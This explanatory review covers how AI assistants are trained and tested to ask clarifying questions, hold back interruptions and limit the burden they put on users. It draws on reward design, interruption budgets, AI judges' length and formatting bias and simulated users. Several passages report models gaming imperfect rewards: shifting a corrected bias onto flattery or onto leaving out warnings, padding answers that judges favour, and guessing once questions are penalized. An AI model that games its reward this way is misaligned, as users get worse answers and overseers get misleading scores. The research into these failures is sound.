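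This experiment used one small model and one reward model, and a gentler penalty might have done less harm. The general warning is better supported, because the researchers prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it. The test has to use answers that the model writes, or that the reward model selects, after the correction. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution, including the method of Fein and colleagues, which two of the same researchers led.

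They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and flattery. For an assistant, missing warnings belong on that list too, since Cahyono found that a preference for brevity made models leave warnings out. A developer who can check correctness could also penalize length only among correct answers, so that a short wrong answer never scores higher than a long correct one.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

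Scoring one reply at a time also discourages questions, because a question leaves the user without an answer for the moment. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model on what its reply leads to instead. The method has four steps:

1. The model drafts several possible replies, some of which may be questions.
2. For each one, a simulated user with a hidden goal continues the conversation for a few turns.
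3. The system scores each resulting conversation and averages the scores for each reply.
4. Training makes the replies with higher averages more likely.

The score for a conversation is

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + an AI judge's rating

where the tokens include what the user reads and writes, and the rating, from 0 to 1, is for qualities such as engagement. In one example, a user wanted code to split a text file into words. The untrained model wrote it at once and also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The trained model first asked about such choices, and its code passed every test. An AI judge that saw only the first reply preferred the untrained model's, because it looked more complete. The judgement reversed once the score included the next two or three turns.

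Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants. People using the trained model took 10.4% less time than those using the ordinary model, and 15.6% less than those using a model that had only been told to ask questions. One person complained that the model told to ask questions "asked me the same questions over and over". The paper reports a 17.6% rise in satisfaction, but *CollabLLM*, a summary by Microsoft, where several of the researchers work, reports that people rated the interaction 0.14 points out of 10 higher than with the better alternative. The time saving is more convincing, though everyone had to exchange at least eight messages, so the study could not show whether an assistant could have finished in fewer.

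The trained model also asked for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, training raised the rate from 16% to 53% on ambiguous questions, but also from 10% to 28% on clear ones. This may be partly because the score penalizes tokens, and a clarifying question uses few, while the judge gives points for engagement, which even a needless question can get.

### Paying for what a question brings in

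Two methods from 2026 reward a question for the information in its answer, a training version of the value of information. In the first, CIGAsk, Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, add up three rewards. One is for the accuracy of the final answer. The second is for each question, and compares how probable the correct final answer is with and without the user's reply:

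gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 40% to 80%, the gain is 0.69, and the model receives 0.3 times that, or about 0.21. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probabilities. When the model in training estimated them itself, the scoring shifted as the model changed, and the model learned much less.

The third reward depends on whether the model asks a clarifying question. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for answering an ambiguous request without asking or for asking about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear request directly.

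Training starts with about 1,300 example conversations. The model then makes five attempts at each request, with up to three questions in each, while GPT-4o plays the user. Attempts that score above the average of the five become more likely. One request was for a company's "operating loss carryforward", in a table that covered two years. A model without this training asked, "Could you provide more context?", learned nothing and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

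On 1,952 financial questions, the trained 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous ones and 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous, so out of 100, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. Most of its clarifying questions would therefore be needless. The same training worked far better on another model, Gemma 2 9B, which would ask 13 useful clarifying questions and about 3 needless ones per 100.

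Both rewards for questions mattered. Without the reward for deciding whether to ask, the model asked a question for only 17% of ambiguous requests. Without the reward for information, it still asked one for 76% of them, but its answers afterwards were less accurate.

The second method trains a small separate model only to ask questions on an agent's behalf. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a question by how much the reply raises the probability of the user's true goal. Asking nothing scores zero, and a pointless question tends to score below zero because the irrelevant exchange makes the goal slightly harder to predict. For each situation, the model proposes a group of questions, a simulated user answers them, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

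The researchers trained the questioner on simulated customer service for a shop, then tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. With one agent, it asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training, and the agent completed 17.8% of tasks, up from 14.9%. Across five agents, the average success rate was 27.3% with the trained questioner and 23.6% without a questioner. With so few tasks, gains of this size could be partly due to chance.

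The choice of reward seems to matter more than the amount of training. When Deng and colleagues instead used an AI judge's rating of each question's quality as the reward, the model asked 2.9 questions per task and the agent's success rate fell to 13.2%. A question can be polite, clear and relevant without getting the agent any information it needs.

Each task in AskBench, from *When and What to Ask* (2026), has a list of the facts the assistant lacks, and an AI judge, playing the user, reveals only those the assistant asks for. The lists can also serve as a marking scheme during training, though Li and colleagues object that preparing one for every task is impractical on a large scale.

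### Setting the price of a question

None of these rewards directly accounts for the user's time. In the method of Deng and colleagues, a question that adds a little information still scores higher than not asking. The obvious remedy is to penalize each question. Suppose a model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, loses c for each question, and the user's reply always leads it to the right answer. Of 100 requests, 20 are ambiguous, and the model guesses right on 60% of them. The other 80 are nearly clear, and it guesses right on 95% of them. Before the penalty, asking is therefore worth 0.4 on an ambiguous request and 0.05 on a nearly clear one.

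| Charge per question (c) | What the model learns | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ask about everything | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Ask only about ambiguous requests | 20 | 4 |
| 0.5 | Never ask | 0 | 12 |

At 0.5, the model has learned to guess. A developer who counted only the questions would think the training had worked perfectly and would miss the 12 wrong answers, which users would then find.

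If a model has stopped asking questions, lowering the penalty for asking may not make it start again. This kind of training can only strengthen behavior the model already shows sometimes, and a model that never asks produces no evidence that asking would have helped. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues gave their model a separate reward for deciding whether to ask, since a reward for good questions has no effect in a conversation without any questions.

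The penalty for asking a question, c, should reflect the user's time rather than whichever value gives the best test score. If a right answer saves ten minutes and a question takes one, c is 0.1. The penalty for a wrong answer also has to reflect the stakes, as it did for the restaurant with the large deposit. A model trained only on tasks where every mistake has the same penalty will learn to be as cautious about booking a restaurant as about making a bank transfer.

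The right penalty for asking a question also varies with the user and the moment. In their work on steerable clarification policies, Berant and colleagues (2025) make the penalty an adjustable number in training so that a user or developer can set it later. According to Li and colleagues, the resulting model asked for clarification on about 43% of ambiguous financial questions and 21% of clear ones. CIGAsk doesn't let users or developers adjust the penalty this way, but it was more selective with the same base model, though the two tests differed.

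### Learning when to stay silent

For proactive messages, training has to teach the model when to do nothing. PRISM, the system that Fu and colleagues built to decide when to offer help, learned this from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The larger model estimated for each moment whether the user needed help and whether they would accept it. Fu and colleagues then ranked these examples by

accepted − (estimated need − actual need)² − (estimated acceptance − actual acceptance)²

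where each actual value is 1 or 0, and the last term applies only if the larger model predicted a need. If it was 90% sure that the user needed help and they did, the example loses 0.01. If they didn't, it loses 0.81. The smaller model trained on only the best 1,800 examples, less than a third of the total. Its offers were worth making 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a model that trained on all of them, and it missed hardly any more occasions for help.

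When the system decided by acceptance alone and ignored need, its precision fell to 46%. Fu and colleagues think this happened because people often accept a useful suggestion that comes at a bad time. An accepted offer is therefore weak evidence that the assistant was right to interrupt, which matters to any company that trains on clicks.

Ding, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProActor*, use trial and error instead of examples. Their agent follows a conversation, such as one between a customer and a support worker, and decides when to start an action. Because there is rarely one right moment, they mark a window of acceptable turns. One version of their reward changes its weights as training proceeds:

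| Stage of training | Choosing the right action | Acting early enough | Acting when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Middle third | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Last third | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |

Ding and colleagues let the agent learn what acting achieves before penalizing it for false alarms. They report better timing with little change in how well the agent chose its actions. The same schedule might help with questions, because a penalty that starts low and rises gives the model time to learn which ones are worth asking.

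Liu and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both separate deciding whether to speak from writing the message, so a company can make the assistant quieter for some users without retraining it. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) does the same for assistants that watch the physical world.

### What simulated users leave out

Most of this training uses simulated users, because no company could ask real people millions of practice questions. A badly designed one teaches the assistant bad habits. For example, if it reveals everything when asked "Can you tell me more?", the assistant learns to ask only that. Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulated user that gave information only in response to specific questions.

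An unreliable simulated user can teach the assistant not to ask clarifying questions. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in that role with a much smaller model, whose replies fitted the user's real intention in only one of the eight cases they checked. For example, when asked which expense the user meant, it named the wrong one. The assistant trained with the smaller model asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% for the one trained with GPT-4o.

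Even a good simulated user differs from a person in ways that matter for attention. The one in CIGAsk knows exactly what it wants, replies at once in under 20 words, is as patient with the third question as with the first, and never walks away. It has no other work to return to, so the assistant has no way to learn when a question is badly timed. It also never needs the examples and explanations that helped the shoppers in Saracay and colleagues' study, so the assistant won't learn to offer them.

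Real people notice problems that simulated users miss. In the CollabLLM study, some complained that the trained assistant asked them to repeat information they had already given. Repeating information took the study's simulated users only a few tokens. Developers could make simulated users more realistic by having some of them reply late, answer wrongly, lose patience or leave. They could also penalize the assistant more for a repeated question than for a new one. To set those penalties, they would still need to measure how real people react.

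## How to measure what an assistant costs its user

The number of words an assistant writes or questions it asks is not a good guide to the burden on its user, though these counts are the easiest way to measure how much attention it takes. *Ask Less, Ask Better* compares two agents that each ask a customer one question. One asks the customer to confirm which order they mean, though they have only one. The other proposes a replacement product, which only the customer can approve. The counts are the same, but the first question wastes the customer's time.

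### A price for each question

The researchers, from Columbia University and Oracle, give every optional question a score that they call its user-attention cost:

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is how easy the question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and v is how much it was worth asking, from 0 to 10. Each question therefore counts as 1 point, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable. An AI judge gives both scores. To score v, it reads the conversation up to that point but not the user's reply. It considers whether the agent needs the answer, whether the agent could find it without asking, and whether the user can supply it.

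Suppose an agent handling a coat exchange asks the customer which of two sizes they want. If the question scores 16 for readability and 9 for value, it costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. Another agent asks for an address the customer has already given. That question scores 18 for readability but only 1 for value, so it costs 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2.0. The second question is easier to read but costs about 50% more.

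These units aren't minutes. The researchers gave the two surcharges equal weight for simplicity, before they collected any human judgements. The score also doesn't depend on what the user is doing at the time, so a question during a meeting counts the same as one that comes straight after the request.

Including a question's value in its cost also leads to double counting if that cost is then subtracted from the task score, because a useful question already raises the score by helping the agent do the task better. The researchers mostly avoid this problem by reporting the cost and the task score separately, and they found similar savings when they simply counted questions.

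### What a limit on questions saves

One study tested interruption budgets with eight models on 382 customer-service tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. GPT-5.5 played the customer and revealed preferences only when the agent asked. Agents without a limit asked an average of 2.8 optional questions per task and scored 49.4 out of 100. Agents that could ask none scored 35.4, 14 points lower.

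| Most optional questions allowed | Reduction in user-attention cost | Points lost | Share of the 14 points kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The researchers also report that agents with these limits kept 86% to 94% of their total score. Those percentages understate the effect of the limits, because even agents that asked nothing kept 72%. The last column is a fairer guide. It shows that agents limited to one question lost half of what they had gained by asking.

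Whether a limit of three questions is worthwhile depends on how the user weighs task quality against cost. The questions it prevented had raised quality by only 1.8 points per unit of cost, about half the average for all questions. A user who would give up two points to avoid one unit of cost is therefore slightly better off with the limit, but one who would give up less than 1.8 is better off letting the agent ask.

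The effect of a limit on questions also depends on the task. In online shopping, agents limited to one message kept 93% of the gain from asking, compared with 20% to 35% in the other three areas, and a single message can ask a shopper about size, colour and price together. A limit of three messages raised the cost of shopping tasks by 10%, because the instructions told agents how many questions they could ask, and several models then asked more than they had before.

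The budget doesn't count requests that the company's rules require, such as checking a customer's identity. There were more than three of these per task, and they take the customer's attention too. When the researchers counted each one as 1, the savings fell to 38%, 27% and 17%.

Telling agents to ask sparingly worked much less well than enforcing a limit. The instruction reduced the burden on the user by 16% and lowered the score by 2.4 points, while a limit of three questions reduced the burden by more than twice as much with a similar drop in score.

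### Remembering what the user has said

A limit controls how many questions an agent asks but not which ones. To improve the choice of questions, the researchers added "memory-guided review". Before the agent sends a question, the same model checks it against a word-for-word record of the user's replies and a summary of what the agent has found. It can then approve, rewrite or block the question.

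Under the same limits, the review lowered the user-attention cost by a further 13%, but it also lowered the task score by 0.8 points. Agents asked 20% fewer of the questions that the judge rated 4 or below for value, but only 5% fewer of those rated 8 or above. The review took about eight seconds of computing per task.

The benefit came from the memory. When agents reviewed their questions without it, they dropped good and bad ones at about the same rate and scored slightly lower than agents that did no review and placed the same burden on the user. An agent can't recognise a repeated question if it no longer has the user's first answer.

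Models differed far more than these methods did. With no limit on questions, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than 7 points per unit of cost, while none of the other six gained more than 3.3. On telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. So it would be a mistake to set a single limit for all models. If a unit of cost is worth three points to the user, the three most efficient models did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one.

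### Questions the agent should have asked

An agent that buys the wrong coat without asking anything uses none of its user's attention, so a tester must also measure what the agent failed to find out. In the shopping tasks, the simulated customer began with a request such as "Find me milks & creams" and held back about seven requirements, such as a package size or a price limit. Even when agents could ask without limit, their main fault was asking too little, and they obtained only 31% of these requirements, or about two of the seven.

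Memory-guided review made this worse. Agents with a limit obtained 28% of the requirements without the review and 23% with it, though the questions they asked had a higher average value. The review often treated the options on a product page as an answer to the question, even though a list of the waist sizes in stock, for example, doesn't show which one the customer wears.

The researchers then changed the rule for shopping tasks so that the review could block a question only if it pointed to an actual answer or explained why no answer would matter. In three models, this raised the task score from 40.0 to 45.2. The value of the questions fell slightly, so a tester who measured only that might have rejected the change.

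### Whether people agree with the score

To check the user-attention cost against human opinion, two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations without knowing which model or method produced each one. In 60 of the pairs, one agent asked more questions than the other, and the annotators found its conversation more tiring in only 62.5% of their answers, when guessing would give 50%. In the other 60 pairs, both agents asked the same number of questions, and the annotators chose the conversation with the higher user-attention cost as more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties.

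Nearly all of this agreement came from the value score, which alone matched their choices 74% of the time. Readability and the number of words in the questions each matched 57% of the time on their own, which is not clearly better than guessing. Reading effort may still matter, because the questions in these pairs differed little in readability.

The panel was only two people, and they read finished transcripts without having to look up an order number or get back to other work afterwards. Their answers support using the score to judge which conversation looks more tiring, but they can't show how much time or energy a real customer would lose.

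The score also depends on the judge. In a separate check of question value, the researchers' judge, an OpenAI model, agreed with annotators 90% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Grok 4.6, with the same instructions, agreed with them 77% of the time. On a sample of about 2,000 questions, memory-guided review raised question value by 3.5 points out of 100 when the OpenAI model was the judge, and by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance, when Grok was.

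### Judges that prefer longer answers

AI judges also rate whole answers, and many of them have a length bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured it with 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. The bias is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. A judge that chose the longer answer 60% of the time and the shorter one 20% of the time would score +0.40. Soumik measured a bias towards formatting such as headings and bullet points in the same way:

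| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards formatted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The judges could recognise an incomplete answer. When Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, they preferred the full version at least 88% of the time. They handled padding and formatting less well. On 30 sampled pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it at least 73% of the time.

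Soumik counts a tie as the unbiased verdict on the expanded answers. But if two answers contain the same facts, the shorter one is usually better for a busy reader. By that standard, even Claude Sonnet 4 did not penalize padding enough. None of the correction methods Soumik compared reduced the length bias in every judge. These judges are more than a year old, so a developer should run a similar test on whichever judge it uses now.

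AI judges of spoken answers have the same problem. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) found in *Audio Judge* that when people had rated two answers as equally good, every AI judge they tested tended to prefer the longer one.

### Taking length out of a comparison

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical correction for length bias in AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, usually on 805 prompts. The correction estimates how much the model, the prompt and the difference in length each contribute to the judge's preference. It then sets the difference in length to zero and recalculates how often the model would win (*SP^2DPO*, 2026).

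In simplified form, leaving out the prompt,

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality + length))

Suppose a model's quality adds 0.2 to its log-odds of winning a comparison, and its longer answers add 0.8. The model wins 73% of comparisons but would win 55% with the length term set to zero, so most of its apparent lead comes from writing more.

According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the length correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's model rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. But developers can still influence the corrected score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the answer length specified in its instructions. The correction also needs both long and short answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*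 (2024) warns that the corrected score may be inaccurate for a model that nearly always writes long answers.

The correction stops length from raising an answer's score, but it doesn't penalize length. If a 600-word answer and a 150-word answer are equally good, they get the same score, although the long one takes almost two minutes more to read. A tester who cares about attention should therefore report the reading time next to the corrected score.

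### How forthcoming a simulated user should be

The results of these tests also depend on who plays the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models simulating users, and succeeded 77.8% of the time with the easiest one.

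One task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, the order number, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered all three requests in full sentences, saying it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. An agent tested on simulated customers like GPT-4o will seem to need fewer questions than it would with real people.

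Making simulated users more realistic is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulated user to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 because it overdid some of these behaviours. Training may work better. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes research by Naous and colleagues, who trained simulated users on real conversations and found that assistants performed substantially worse with them.

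A simulated user can also represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user.

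The customers in the tests of interruption budgets, by contrast, may have been too reserved. Their instructions were to begin with one short sentence and never volunteer anything. When the researchers used the original, less strict instructions for some of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's user-attention cost without a limit on questions fell by 47%. With a limit of one question, memory-guided review raised the model's score by 11.7 points with the reserved customers but lowered it by 2.5 points with the less reserved ones. The limits reduced the user-attention cost with both kinds of customer.

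The man returning the air purifier was in between. He named the product and the fault at once, then volunteered very little else. Until we have better evidence about how much people volunteer, testers should try both kinds of customer. Zhou and colleagues recommend first using simulated users to compare agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks and reporting whether the agents' ranking changes.

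### What to record in everyday use

Real customers would still not be enough to measure the whole attention cost, because people in a test have nothing else to do. That requires a field study, in which people use an assistant during their ordinary work. The researchers could randomly assign them to one of two versions and record six things:

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Time to finish | Minutes from the request to a usable result, and how many of them the user spent |
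| Resumption lag | Times of clicks and keystrokes after each interruption |
| Precision | Share of a random sample of messages that users later rate as worth sending |
| Missed messages | Withheld messages that users say they wanted, and problems they discovered too late |
| Perceived workload | Short ratings of effort, stress and frustration |
| Messages switched off | Which kinds users turned off, and when |

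Researchers should record the user's time separately from the agent's, because an agent that works for three hours overnight may take only two minutes of the user's attention. They should also check the finished work for mistakes, because students in a study by Altmann and colleagues lost their place after interruptions that hardly slowed them down.

Software can time the resumption lag when the user returns to a document, but not to a conversation or a book. It doesn't need to store what people type. To measure perceived workload, the researchers could borrow two items from Zhou and colleagues' survey: whether there were too few, too many or about the right number of clarifying questions, and how much effort the answers took. Surveying participants once a day is enough, since a survey after every message would add to the workload it was measuring.

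Precision and missed messages are useful only together. Suppose 15 things happen in a week that a user would want to know about. One version of the assistant sends 40 messages, including 14 of the 15. The other sends 12, including 9. The second version has higher precision, 75% compared with 35%, but it misses six things instead of one.

If every message takes 2 minutes, including the time to get back to work, and every useful one saves 10, the first version saves the user 60 minutes overall and the quieter one saves 66. But if one of the messages that only the first version sent had saved an hour instead of 10 minutes, the first version would be well ahead, with 110 minutes. The researchers therefore need to estimate how much time each missed message would have saved, as well as count the missed messages.

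The study should last several weeks, because people may put up with 40 messages in the first week and turn them off in the third. The results have to include the people who turn them off. Otherwise the researchers would be comparing everyone who had the quieter version with only the most patient users of the noisier one.
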